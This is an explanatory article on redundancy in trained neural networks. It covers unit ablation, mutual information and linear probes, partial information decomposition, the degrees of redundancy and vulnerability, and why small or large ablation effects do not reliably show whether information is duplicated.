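# Redundancy in learned neural representations and how unit ablation measures it

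## Units, ablation and domain randomisation

An artificial neural network consists of many small calculating elements, called units, joined by connections whose weights are set by training on examples. A trained network may hold the same information in several units. This overlap, called redundancy, can let the network lose a unit and still work much as before. Researchers usually test for redundancy by unit ablation, in which they silence one unit in the trained network and measure how far the network's performance falls. The test matters to engineers who want smaller networks and to anyone who wants to explain what a single unit does.

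### Layers, units and the readout

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a small network to classify handwritten digits. Its input is the 784 brightness values of a 28 by 28 pixel image. These feed a layer of 20 units, which feeds a layer of 10, which feeds 10 output units, one for each digit. The two middle layers are called "hidden" because they are neither input nor output.

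Every hidden unit does the same small sum. It multiplies each incoming number x by the weight w of that connection, adds up the products, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not:

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

The result, a, is the unit's activation (or activity) for that image. With inputs of 0.5 and 1.0 and weights of 2 and −0.4, the activation is 0.6; reversing the sign of both weights makes it 0. The output units instead turn their totals into probabilities, and the most probable digit is the network's answer. The network has 15,980 weights, which started as random numbers. Training adjusted them over 100 passes through 60,000 images to make the network's answers more accurate. The trained network correctly classified 94.64% of 10,000 other images.

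A layer's readout is whatever uses its activations. For the first hidden layer of the digit network, the readout is the second hidden layer and the outputs. A researcher can also attach a new readout. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* froze an image network, trained a new linear classifier on one of its late layers, and then set chosen units to zero to see which categories were recognised less accurately. The choice of readout affects what a test can find, because a layer may contain information that the network's own later layers don't use but a new classifier could.

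Networks that process camera images mostly use convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and records the response at every position. The responses from one filter form a feature map, or output channel. By convention, the whole map counts as one unit because a single set of weights produces it, so ablating the unit means silencing the map at every position.

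### Ablation, step by step

The basic procedure is short.

1. Run the network with nothing ablated on a test set and record its score, the intact performance.
2. Choose a unit and fix its activation at a set value, most simply zero, for every input.
3. Run the same test again without retraining anything. The intact performance minus the new score is that unit's ablation effect.
4. Restore the unit and go on to the next one.

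Meyes and colleagues silenced a unit by setting all its incoming weights to zero, which in their network is equivalent to fixing its activation at zero. Choosing what value to use in general is harder than it looks. In the first hidden layer, ablating unit 12 did the most damage, lowering accuracy by 44.5 percentage points and leaving the network correct on about half the images. Accuracy on the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9 dropped by more than 80 points each, while most other digits lost fewer than 10. Ablating unit 19 lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points and affected the digit 1 far more than the rest. Ablating unit 6 lowered it by only 1.4 points, and three more of the 20 units mattered about as little, so these four were the best candidates for removal to make the network smaller.

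Removing unit 3 lowered the network's overall score by 25.4 points but improved its recognition of the digit 5 by 5.7 points. The measured effect of an ablation therefore always depends on the score used, and a unit that looks unimportant on the average over all digits could still matter for one of them.

### Bits, mutual information and probes

We need a measure of information to say that two units hold the same information, and the standard measure is based on uncertainty. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) gives the example of a classifier that has to detect whether a picture of the savannah contains a lion. The answer is yes or no, so it contains at most one bit of information, however many pixels the picture has.

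Entropy makes this exact. If Y is the answer and p(y) the probability of each possible answer, the entropy of Y in bits is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

When half the pictures contain a lion, H(Y) is 1 bit. When only one in ten does, it is about 0.47 bits, since a blind guess of "no lion" is usually right and there is less left to learn. The mutual information between a unit's activation A and the answer is the amount by which knowing the activation reduces this uncertainty:

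I(A;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

Suppose half the pictures contain a lion. A unit that is active exactly when there is a lion has 1 bit of mutual information with the lion's presence, and a unit that switches on and off at random has none. A unit that is right nine times in ten, equally often for both kinds of picture, leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty and so supplies 0.53. If a second unit copies the perfect one, each alone supplies 1 bit, but the two together still supply only 1 bit, because that is all the information there is about whether a picture contains a lion. Removing either unit therefore loses no information about lions. This is the simplest form of redundancy, though real units are rarely exact copies and the general definition takes more care.

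By the data processing inequality, if a layer computes its activations only from those of the previous layer, it cannot have more mutual information with the answer than the previous layer has. It can still make that information easier to use, which researchers commonly measure with a linear probe. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from weighted sums of a layer's activations, while the network itself stays unchanged. If the probe predicts well on new inputs, the layer holds the property in a form that weighted sums can recover.

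Alain and Bengio fitted linear probes at different depths of ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. Probe error fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% at the last of the network's 16 blocks. The pixels already contained all the information, but in a form that a linear classifier could not use. A failed probe therefore does not show that information is missing. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes between what is present in a layer and what is linearly decodable from it.

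In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge care in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network, since later layers may not use it. Ablation instead tests whether the readout depends on a unit, but it does not directly measure what the unit contains.

### Simulators and domain randomisation

The digit network learned from images paired with the right answers. Robots often learn by reinforcement learning instead, in which a program, called the agent, improves by trial and reward. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, chooses an action according to its policy, which here is a neural network, and then receives a number, called the reward. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the agent's expected total reward, usually counting later rewards a little less than early ones. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement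 Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which the agent moves a simulated robot arm towards a target. The agent earns a reward of 1 if the end of the arm comes within 10 cm of the target's centre and nothing otherwise.

Learning like this can take millions of attempts, many of them clumsy, and a physical robot is slow and breakable. So researchers train in a simulator, but the simulator is wrong in many small ways. Real joints bend, surfaces slip, battery voltage drops and cameras add noise. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, which is the difference in how well a single policy does in each. A robust enough policy can have a small performance gap even where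 the reality gap is large.

In domain randomisation, the researcher varies the simulator at random during training instead of making it more faithful. The range of variation is meant to be wide enough that the real world should look like one more variation. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, tried this on a network that locates objects on a table from a single camera image. They trained it only on labelled, unrealistic synthetic images, without reinforcement learning. For every image they changed the positions of the objects, the lights and the camera, added up to ten distracting objects, and covered each surface with a random colour, gradient or checker pattern. The network located objects to within about 1.5 cm on average in 480 real webcam photographs, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. Tobin and colleagues found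 this accurate enough to guide a robot in grasping objects amid clutter.

Others soon randomised the physics too, varying masses, friction and delays. The technique has since contributed to four-legged walking, drone racing and a robot hand that manipulates a Rubik's Cube, but it does not fully make up for a bad simulator. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, describe a four-legged robot for which randomising the physics was not enough. Its designers first had to model the motors better, and then randomised only what remained uncertain.

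Dai and colleagues randomised only appearance. They changed the colours and textures of everything in the scene except the target at every time step, and trained other agents without randomisation for comparison. These pairs of agents are useful for studying redundancy because they share a task and an architecture but differ in the amount of variation in their training. The ablation procedure stays the same, except that the score is the share of target positions on a fixed grid that the arm reaches in time, instead of accuracy on a set of images.

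### From brain lesions to pruning

The term "ablation" comes from surgery, and the reasoning behind it is about two centuries old. The French physician Pierre Flourens removed parts of animals' brains and observed which abilities the animals lost. They lost balance and coordination without the cerebellum, and movement and judgement without the cerebrum. Smaller lesions produced no specific deficits, so Flourens concluded that cognitive functions are spread over the whole cerebrum. *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?* points out, however, that the instruments of the time could not make precise lesions, which may partly explain his conclusion.

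His contemporary Franz Joseph Gall, who held that each mental faculty had its own organ in the brain, disputed the method. According to *Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum*, he doubted that anyone could confine the damage to the part they meant to remove, and denied that losing a function after an injury shows that the injured part alone was responsible for it. His objection was a good one, and it applies to networks as well.

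Later evidence was mixed. Cases of brain damage in patients seemed to support localisation. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* cites Victor Leborgne, whose case tied speech to a region of the frontal lobe, and Henry Molaison, whose case tied memory to the hippocampi. The American psychobiologist Karl Lashley, who worked largely with rats, took the opposite view. According to Liggieri (2026), in *The Influence of "Background Theories"*, Lashley reported in 1929 that for some habits the speed of learning after an injury depended on how much of the cortex was damaged and hardly at all on where. Small injuries did little harm, and Lashley explained this by proposing that the remaining tissue could take over from what was lost.

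The same questions came up for artificial networks in the late 1980s because nobody knew in advance how many units a problem needed. A network with too few units could not learn the problem, while extra units made it run slowly on the computers of the day. In *Neural net pruning*, Sietsma and Dow (1988) proposed training a network that was larger than necessary and then removing units. The designer could remove a unit that had the same output for every training example. If two units' outputs always agreed or were always opposite, the designer could merge them, combining their outgoing weights so that the next layer received the same totals as before. Sietsma and Dow also looked for redundancy that could not be found by comparing pairs of units. For example, if three on-off units only have to distinguish four patterns, one is unnecessary because two such units have four joint states. This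 can be true even if no unit copies another.

Unlike pruning with the merging step, plain ablation leaves all other weights unchanged. Silencing one of two identical units still leaves the next layer with all the information, but it halves the pair's contribution to that layer, and performance may well drop. Even a large ablation effect therefore does not prove that the information was held in only one place.

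In the same year, Mozer and Smolensky gave a formula for the single-unit test in *Skeletonization*. They defined the relevance of a unit as the network's error without it minus the error with it, which is the ablation effect measured in error instead of correct answers. Measuring relevance directly takes a full pass through the training examples for every unit, which was too slow for them, so they used an approximation based on derivatives. They had expected a network with spare hidden units to use them all, and were surprised that removing one often left performance above the required standard with no further training.

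One of their toy problems shows why that finding is hard to interpret. A network had four inputs, A to D, whose correlations with the correct output were 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. Removing A ruined the network's performance, while removing B, C or D made almost no difference. D carried no useful information. B carried a good deal, but A already supplied all of it. B and D have nearly the same relevance scores, so only someone who already knew the correlations could tell the two cases apart. Nobody knows the equivalent correlations for the hidden units of a trained network, so when removing a unit does little, that result doesn't show whether the unit carried nothing useful or its information was also held elsewhere.

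## What it means for a representation to be redundant

People who call a layer redundant may mean that some of its units are copies of others, that some activations are weighted sums of the rest, or that several units each supply the same information about the task. Sometimes they only mean that a feature is spread over many units, which can happen without any redundancy. Even a small layer can have some of these properties without the others, and they need different tests.

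### Copies and linear dependence

The simplest case is two units that have the same output for every input. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) consider two such units that also have high mutual information with the class. Ranking units by mutual information puts both near the top, although the network needs only one and Sietsma and Dow's merging step would remove the other.

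The same repair works when no unit copies another but one activation is always a weighted sum of others. Suppose a₃ = a₁ + 2a₂ for every input. Then

w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ = (w₁ + w₃)a₁ + (w₂ + 2w₃)a₂

so an engineer can delete unit 3, change two weights, and leave the next layer's total as it was. Unit 1 or unit 2 could go instead, since either can be worked out from the other two. The layer can spare any one of the three, but in general not two.

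Bi, Zhu and Calhoun (2025), in *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization*, extend this idea by defining redundancy as any statistical dependence among units. For normally distributed activations with correlation matrix C, one version of their measure is −½ log det C, which is 0 for two uncorrelated units and about 1.2 bits for two units with a correlation of 0.9. Another version is 1 − r/D for a layer of D units, where r is the effective rank, roughly the number of separate directions in which the layer's activity varies. Two identical units have an effective rank of 1, so their redundancy is one half.

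Because these measures need no labels, they are convenient for deciding how far a layer could be compressed, but they can't show whether any particular information is duplicated. Two units that both track the brightness of a picture are highly redundant by these measures, even if the task is to find lions and brightness is irrelevant to it.

### Why spread is not redundancy

A distributed representation carries a feature in the joint activity of many units. Two such representations can differ in how redundant they are, as two imaginary layers of a thousand units each illustrate. In both layers, the feature z is +1 or −1 equally often, and every unit carries an equal share of it.

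The first layer spreads the feature as evenly as possible, yet every unit is indispensable. Each activation is z/1000 plus normally distributed background activity from other features, typically about 10 in size. The backgrounds always add up to zero across the layer, so a readout that sums all thousand activations gets z exactly. If one unit is lost, the remaining backgrounds no longer cancel, and the sum is typically off by about ten times the size of z. Even a newly fitted readout could then recover z correctly only about 54% of the time.

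In the second layer, each unit's activation is 0.1z plus a background of size 1 that is independent of the other units' backgrounds. Guessing z from one unit is right 54% of the time. Guessing it from the sum of all thousand units is right 99.9% of the time, and removing any one unit does not noticeably change that accuracy.

Losing a unit affects the two layers in opposite ways, but both lose z if a single direction is removed. In each layer, one weighted sum of the activations (here with equal weights) contains all the information about z. Subtracting the layer's average activation from every unit removes that direction, which erases z for any readout and leaves the other 999 dimensions of activity unchanged. The second layer's representation of z is therefore redundant with respect to losing a unit but not with respect to losing this direction, so whether a feature is redundant depends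 on what is removed.

Features in real networks can be erased in this way too. *LEACE* (2023) shows that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. A projection must therefore remove every direction in which the activations covary with the class label, which for two classes is a single direction. When the method was applied to the activations of BERT, a language model, on short biographies, linear prediction of the person's gender fell to chance, while accuracy in predicting their profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, so a nonlinear one might still recover some information about the class.

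A feature spread across several dimensions can easily be mistaken for a redundant one. Iterative nullspace projection, an older erasure method, trains a linear probe, removes the directions the probe uses, and repeats with a new probe on what is left. New probes can keep succeeding even if the network doesn't hold many copies of the feature. A probe's weights also compensate for correlations with other features, so the direction it reads along is usually not the direction in which the feature varies. Removing that direction leaves part of the feature for the next probe to find. *LEACE* compares this method with a newer one on parts of speech (18 categories, such as noun and verb). After 20 rounds, the older method had removed 360 dimensions, and a probe could still do better than always guessing the most common category. The newer method removed all linearly available information by removing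 only 17 dimensions.

### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

For a given task, the useful question is which units supply which information about the answer. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, divided the information that two units X₁ and X₂ give about an answer Y into parts, a method now known as partial information decomposition. Redundant information (R) is available from either unit. Unique information (U₁ or U₂) is available from one unit and not from the other. Synergistic information (S) is available only from the two together. The parts have to add up:

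I(X₁;Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂;Y) = R + U₂

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

If both units copy a one-bit answer, the redundancy R is 1 and all the other terms are 0. If the answer is "yes" when exactly one unit is active and "no" otherwise (exclusive-or, or XOR), neither unit alone gives any information about the answer, and the synergy S is 1.

Most cases are less clear, because there are three equations and four unknowns. The mutual informations on the left can be calculated, but R must be defined before the other terms can be found. In an example adapted from Williams and Beer, a picture shows a lion, a zebra or neither, each equally often, so the answer contains log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. Unit 1 is active only for lions and unit 2 only for zebras. Each unit alone supplies 0.918 bits, and together they supply all 1.585, but these figures don't determine how much of the 0.918 bits the units share.

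For each possible answer, Williams and Beer take the smaller of the two amounts of information that the units supply about it, then average these amounts. Here that gives 0.585 bits, because either unit alone always narrows the three possibilities to two or fewer. A simpler definition, minimum mutual information, sets R equal to the smaller of the two units' totals, which is 0.918 bits. A third definition, by Bertschinger and colleagues, comes from decision theory. A unit has unique information if a person could make some decision better with that unit than with the other one. The three definitions divide the same 1.585 bits as follows.

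| Definition of redundancy | R | U₁ | U₂ | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller amount for each answer (Williams and Beer) | 0.585 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Minimum mutual information | 0.918 | 0 | 0 | 0.667 |
| Decision-theoretic | 0.252 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0 |

The lion unit and the zebra unit have synergy under the first two definitions but not under the decision-theoretic one. The difference between R and S is about 0.25 bits in every row because the three equations determine it, however R is defined.

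Minimum mutual information is the easiest definition to compute because it needs only the two single-unit totals, and *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (2026) proves that no other definition that needs only these totals avoids negative parts. However, it compares how much information the units carry and ignores what that information is about. Suppose one unit shows whether there is a lion, another shows whether it is night, and the task is to report both facts, which are independent. Each unit supplies one bit, so minimum mutual information counts one bit as redundant, although the units have no information in common. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (Harder and colleagues, 2012) pointed out that Williams and Beer's definition gives the same odd result. The decision-theoretic definition correctly gives zero, but *Reconsidering unique information* (Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014)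 proved that it cannot be extended to larger sets of units without some parts becoming negative.

*Secret Sharing and Shared Information* (Rauh, 2017) shows that this problem is not limited to one definition. Suppose three units hold two independent coin flips and a third bit that records whether they differ, and the task is to report all three bits. Each bit can be read from its own unit or worked out from the other two, so there are three one-bit pieces of information, each with two sources. If independent units share nothing, as the lion-and-night example suggests, the three pieces cannot overlap, so they add up to three bits. But the whole system contains only two bits, so some other part of the decomposition has to be −1 or lower.

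In *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus, partly because several desired properties of a redundancy measure contradict one another. A statement that two units share 0.4 bits therefore means little without the definition of redundancy used. The decomposition is still useful for small systems, where its parts can distinguish cases that have the same total.

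The other obstacle is that the number of parts grows very quickly with the number of units. With more than two units there are mixed parts, such as information available either from unit 1 or from units 2 and 3 together. Three units have 18 parts, five have 7,579 and six have nearly eight million. Researchers who study larger networks therefore often decompose pairs of units and average the results. *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (Proca, Rosas and colleagues, 2022) does this for small networks with hidden layers of ten units. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) does it for language models, ranking their attention heads (components that carry information between positions in a text) from most synergistic to most redundant. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in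 information decomposition* (2026), that ranking uses minimum mutual information and is calculated from how the heads' activity develops over time. It therefore does not measure redundancy about any particular task.

### The degrees of redundancy and vulnerability

Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, found a way around both obstacles by giving up the individual parts and keeping two averages. The degree of redundancy is the number of single units that can, on average, supply a given piece of the information. For n units, with X standing for all of them together, it is

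r̄ = [I(X₁;Y) + I(X₂;Y) + … + I(Xₙ;Y)] / I(X;Y)

The degree of vulnerability is the number of single units that a piece of the information depends on, on average, in the sense that losing any one of them would make it unavailable:

v̄ = [I(X₁;Y | X₋₁) + I(X₂;Y | X₋₂) + … + I(Xₙ;Y | X₋ₙ)] / I(X;Y)

Here X₋ⱼ means all units except unit j, and I(Xⱼ;Y | X₋ⱼ) is the information unit j adds about Y when all the other units are known.

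The formulas work because of how many times each sum counts a given piece of information. A piece that three units can each supply is included in all three of their mutual informations, so the sum for r̄ counts it three times. A piece available only from units 1 and 2 together is included in neither unit's mutual information, so the sum for r̄ doesn't count it. But each of those units adds that piece once the other is known, so the sum for v̄ counts it twice. We don't have to decide what R means to use these formulas, and every row of the table above gives r̄ = 1.16 and v̄ = 0.84 for the lion unit and the zebra unit. The number of terms also grows only in proportion to the number of units.

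Gutknecht and colleagues illustrate the measures with examples that have three on-off units and a one-bit answer. In COPY, all three units equal the answer. In XOR, the answer is 1 when an odd number of units are active. In UNIQUE, the first unit equals the answer and the other two are random.

| System | Bits from each unit alone | Bits each unit adds to the other two | r̄ | v̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
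| COPY | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 0 |
| XOR | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 3 |
| UNIQUE | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |

r̄ and v̄ are not two ends of one scale, though these three cases might suggest that they are. A counterexample that matters for ablation is a system of three units in which any two are enough to give the answer but no single one is. Cryptographers build such systems to share a secret among several people, and Rauh gives one made of bits. A simpler one has three units, each with three activity levels, 0, 1 and 2. When there is no lion, all three units take the same level, chosen at random. When there is a lion, they take three different levels, in random order. One unit's level is random in both cases, so it reveals nothing about whether there is a lion. Any two units are enough to tell, because their levels match when there is no lion and differ when there is one.

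In this system r̄ is 0 because no unit alone supplies any information, and v̄ is 0 because losing any one unit loses no information. The lion is still represented redundantly in the broad sense, because each of the three pairs supplies the answer. The three units together are robust, but pairwise analysis would suggest a fragile code, because each pair on its own is as synergistic as two units can be. Pairwise analysis also fails for the XOR system, where it finds nothing because no pair of units carries any information.

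If several single units can each supply a piece of information, it survives the loss of any one of them. The reverse doesn't hold, as the three-level system shows. Gutknecht and colleagues even found that, under some conditions, r̄ and v̄ rise together in an error-correcting code sent over a noisy channel.

Because the two measures are averages, they can also have the same values for systems with different structures. In one of Gutknecht and colleagues' examples, the answer has two bits. The first is the XOR of units 1 and 2, and units 3 and 4 each hold a copy of the second. Both r̄ and v̄ equal 1, exactly as for UNIQUE, although no piece of information is held by just one unit. Calculating the measures separately for each pair reveals the difference.

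Many weak contributions can also add up to a high score. In the second of the thousand-unit layers described earlier, r̄ is about 7, although no unit alone is more than four percentage points more accurate than a coin toss. In the first, r̄ is almost 0 and v̄ is over 990. Low values are easier to interpret. If no part of the information is negative, a v̄ below one half guarantees that more than half of the information would remain after the loss of any single unit. r̄ would have to exceed (n + 1)/2, or 50.5 for a hundred units, to guarantee that more than half is available from each of at least two units alone.

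An activation with unlimited precision could in principle encode the entire input in its decimal places, and its mutual information with the answer would mean very little. To apply the formulas to trained networks, Gutknecht and colleagues therefore trained networks whose activations could take only eight levels. They calculated the information over the training set, which they treated as the complete population.

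### What ablation measures

Fixing unit j at a constant value leaves the readout with only the other units. The information lost is exactly I(Xⱼ;Y | X₋ⱼ), which is unit j's term in the formula for v̄. Single-unit ablation therefore provides information about vulnerability. In Gutknecht and colleagues' digit classifier, units with larger terms tended to cause larger drops in accuracy when silenced.

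The drop in performance is not the same thing as the lost information, however. The readout was trained with all units present, and nobody retrains it for the ablation. Gutknecht and colleagues separate the two effects exactly for log loss, a score that measures in bits how improbable the network considered the right answer:

increase in loss = I(Xⱼ;Y | X₋ⱼ) + (mismatch after ablation − mismatch before)

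The mismatch is the extra loss that comes from the readout's not making the best possible use of the activations it receives.

The COPY system shows how large the mismatch can be. Suppose each of the three units is 1 when there is a lion and 0 otherwise, and the readout reports a lion when their sum exceeds 1.5. Silencing one unit lowers the sum for lions from 3 to 2, and the readout still works. With a threshold of 2.5, the intact network is equally accurate, but after the same ablation it never reports a lion. The representation is the same in both cases, and its vulnerability is zero. A large ablation effect is therefore good evidence of vulnerability only if a retrained readout also fails. Ablation can also underestimate vulnerability, because ablating a unit that the readout never used has no effect, even when that unit holds information found nowhere else.

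The link to redundancy is even weaker. Suppose a researcher had a perfect readout and found that silencing a certain unit did not hurt performance. The unit might be one of the three copies in COPY, one of the three-level units that are useful only in pairs, or one of the random units in UNIQUE. Similarly, Mozer and Smolensky's inputs B and D had nearly the same relevance scores for entirely different reasons. Measuring the mutual information between each unit and the answer would distinguish B from D, because B was informative by itself. But random units and three-level units are both uninformative alone, so telling them apart requires looking at units jointly.

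Amjad and colleagues combined both kinds of evidence in a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories. In its third hidden layer, only about 70 of the 250 units were active and informative, and silencing all the others together had a negligible effect. Those others could be pruned, but they were unused rather than redundant. In the fourth hidden layer, which had 500 units, 100 of the informative ones were enough for full accuracy, yet Amjad and colleagues had to silence about 250 before the network could no longer classify. This points to overlap in the information the units carried.

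## Removing one unit at a time

Single-unit ablation takes little compute, only one extra run through the test set for each unit. A network with a thousand units has a thousand ablation effects, which researchers usually summarize. The conclusions they can draw about redundancy depend on the summary, the score, and two assumptions that are easy to make without noticing.

### The ablation effect and its summaries

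In symbols, with P for the intact performance and P₋ⱼ for the performance with unit j ablated, the ablation effect is

Δⱼ = P − P₋ⱼ

The effect of removing a unit is positive if the network does worse without it, zero if the score stays the same, and negative if the network does better. For a score such as log loss, where lower is better, researchers reverse the sign so that damage still counts as positive.

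The common summaries are the mean effect, the largest effect, and the spread of the effects across units, usually their standard deviation. For example, in one layer of ten units, ablating any unit might lower accuracy by 3 percentage points. In another layer of ten, ablating one particular unit might lower accuracy by 30 points and ablating any of the others might have no effect. The mean effect is 3 points in both layers, but the largest effect is 3 points in the first and 30 in the second, and the standard deviation is 0 in the first and 9 in the second.

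The mean effect is the loss to expect when a randomly chosen unit fails. Researchers who compare whole networks tend to use it, and they interpret a lower mean as more redundancy. The largest effect shows whether the network has a single point of failure. The spread of the effects shows whether the network relies on its units about equally or mostly on a few.

All three need some care. If an engineer adds ninety unused units to the uneven layer, the mean falls from 3 points to 0.3, although the layer works exactly as before and holds no new copies of any information. Negative effects also cancel positive ones in the mean. In a very large network, the mean reveals almost nothing about the few units that matter most. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, disabled a language model with over 1.1 billion neurons by silencing just three of them together. Even the largest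 single-unit effect can fail to reveal such a case. In one of their examples, a model still ranked "Paris" first as the capital of France with two critical neurons silenced, but 30,698th with three.

The spread can be unstable for a related reason. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) compares the damage from ablating chosen neurons with the damage from ablating random sets of the same size. A few of the random sets happened to include neurons that the model depended on heavily, and the spread kept growing as the number of random sets increased. The standard deviation of such a distribution depends partly on the number of draws, so a sorted list of the effects is more informative than any one number.

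### Two premises about copies

Researchers who treat a small ablation effect as a sign of redundancy, and a large one as a sign that there is none, rely on two premises:

1. If other units hold the same information as a unit, removing that unit does no harm.
2. If removing a unit does no harm, other units hold the same information.

Both are false, even for very simple networks, as Casper, Boix and colleagues (2021) showed by construction in *Frivolous Units*. They call a unit prunable if removing it does not significantly change the network's output, and redundant if its activity is a weighted sum of the activities of other units in its layer. The simplest redundant unit is an exact copy of another.

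Their constructions start from a narrow network and double its width without changing what it computes. We need to follow only one unit in the last hidden layer. Its activity is u and its weight to the output is θ, so it contributes θu.

If removing a unit does no harm, it doesn't follow that another unit carries the same information. For example, suppose the output is θu and a new unit has activity v, unrelated to u, and an outgoing weight of 0. The output is then θu + 0·v, which is still θu. Removing the new unit changes nothing, even though no other unit carries the information in v.

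Redundant units are not always prunable, because removing a unit can change the output even when an exact copy of it remains. Suppose we replace a unit with activation u and outgoing weight θ by two exact copies with weights ½(θ + b) and ½(θ − b). The weights add up to θ for any b, so the output doesn't change. With θ = 2 and b = 10, for example, the weights are 6 and −4, and the output is 6u − 4u = 2u. Removing the first copy changes the output to −4u, and removing the second changes it to 6u. Increasing b can make the damage arbitrarily large, even though the two units remain exact copies.

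The table gives the output for u = 1 and θ = 2 in these cases and two others.

| Added unit | Weights (original, added) | Intact output | Without the original | Without the added unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, unused | 2, 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Exact copy, unused | 2, 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Exact copy, equal weights | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Exact copy, opposed weights | 6, −4 | 2 | −4 | 6 |

Ablation can't distinguish an unused exact copy of a unit from an unused unrelated unit. With the unused copy, removing the original also wipes out the output, even though all of the original's information is still in the layer.

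Removing a unit can change the output a lot without reducing accuracy. Suppose u is 1 for pictures with a lion and 0 for the rest, and the network reports a lion when the output exceeds 1. With the opposed weights, removing the copy with weight 6 makes the network miss every lion. Removing the copy with weight −4 raises the output for lions from 2 to 6 and leaves every answer correct. The two units have identical activity, but their ablation effects on accuracy are the largest and the smallest in the layer.

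Training may not produce a case this clear-cut, but Casper and colleagues found that copying and robustness can increase by very different amounts as trained networks get wider. They trained image classifiers that differed only in width and in how widely their starting weights varied. When the starting weights varied little, wider networks withstood random ablation of many units much better than narrow ones, though the correlations between units were only slightly higher. When the starting weights varied more, wider networks had much more strongly correlated units but gained less robustness.

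A small ablation effect is better evidence of redundancy when other evidence shows that the network uses the information the unit carries. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a language model with a unit that distinguishes function words, such as "the", from content words. Ablating the unit's readout changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The layer's output also has a direction that separates the two kinds of word, and removing that whole direction did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of the same size. The model therefore used the distinction but didn't need this unit to supply it, so other units must have carried it. The result doesn't show that the model ever used this particular unit's output.

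In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied six neurons in the language model Llama-3.1-8B that together promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". In the six layers that contain these neurons, they silenced all the others of the same type except four that matter for a large share of all texts. They then measured how far the model's next-word predictions moved from those of the intact model, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where 0 means no change. The divergence was 0.06 with all six neurons working and 4.56 with none of them. One neuron by itself reduced it to 0.68, so that neuron could produce most of the group's effect alone. Yet removing it, or any other single neuron, from the full group left the divergence between 0.06 and 0.07.

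A unit's ability to restore the model's behaviour by itself is much stronger evidence of redundancy than a small ablation effect alone. An unused unit would also be harmless to remove, but it couldn't restore the behaviour. The test covered 100 texts on which the group was already known to matter, so it shows how the group works on those texts but not how common such groups are.

### Lost information as a lower bound on damage

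The two premises fail because they don't distinguish the information in the units from how the readout uses it. Gutknecht and colleagues' degree of vulnerability concerns only the information in the units, so it would be useful to know how well it predicts the damage when a unit is removed from a trained network without changing the readout.

Gutknecht and colleagues tested this on ten small digit classifiers that differed in their random starting weights. Each had three hidden layers of five units, giving 150 units across the ten networks. For each unit they calculated vⱼ, its contribution to the degree of vulnerability. This contribution is the share of the layer's information about the digit that is lost without that unit. They then fixed the unit's activation at zero and recorded the drop in accuracy on 60,000 test images. Across the 150 units, vⱼ and the accuracy drop had a rank correlation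 of 0.72, where 1 means that both measures rank the units identically and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated.

The correlation within single layers was 0.47, 0.61 and 0.83, from the earliest layer to the latest, so the pooled figure overstates how well the measure worked in the earliest layer. The measure still did better than the alternatives Gutknecht and colleagues tried, which were the size of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights, two statistics of its activity, and a derivative-based score of the kind used for pruning. None of these correlated significantly with the damage in all three layers.

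Information theory also gives a minimum for the damage. Let p be the network's error rate after the ablation and M the number of possible answers. Someone who knows the network's answer may still be unsure of the right one. To remove that doubt, they have to learn whether the network was wrong, which takes on average at most h(p) bits, where h(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability p. If it was wrong, they also have to learn which of the other M − 1 answers is right, which takes at most log₂(M − 1) bits. The uncertainty that remains after the ablation therefore cannot exceed the sum of these, a result known as Fano's inequality:

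H(Y | X₋ⱼ) ≤ h(p) + p log₂(M − 1)

For error rates below that of random guessing, the right-hand side grows with p, so a large remaining uncertainty forces a high error rate. Suppose a layer fully determines which of ten equally common digits a picture shows, and losing one unit leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. Then at least 13.5% of the answers must be wrong, however good the readout is. If the loss leaves only 0.1 bits, the minimum is about 0.9%. Subtracting the intact network's error rate from this minimum gives a lower bound on the drop in accuracy.

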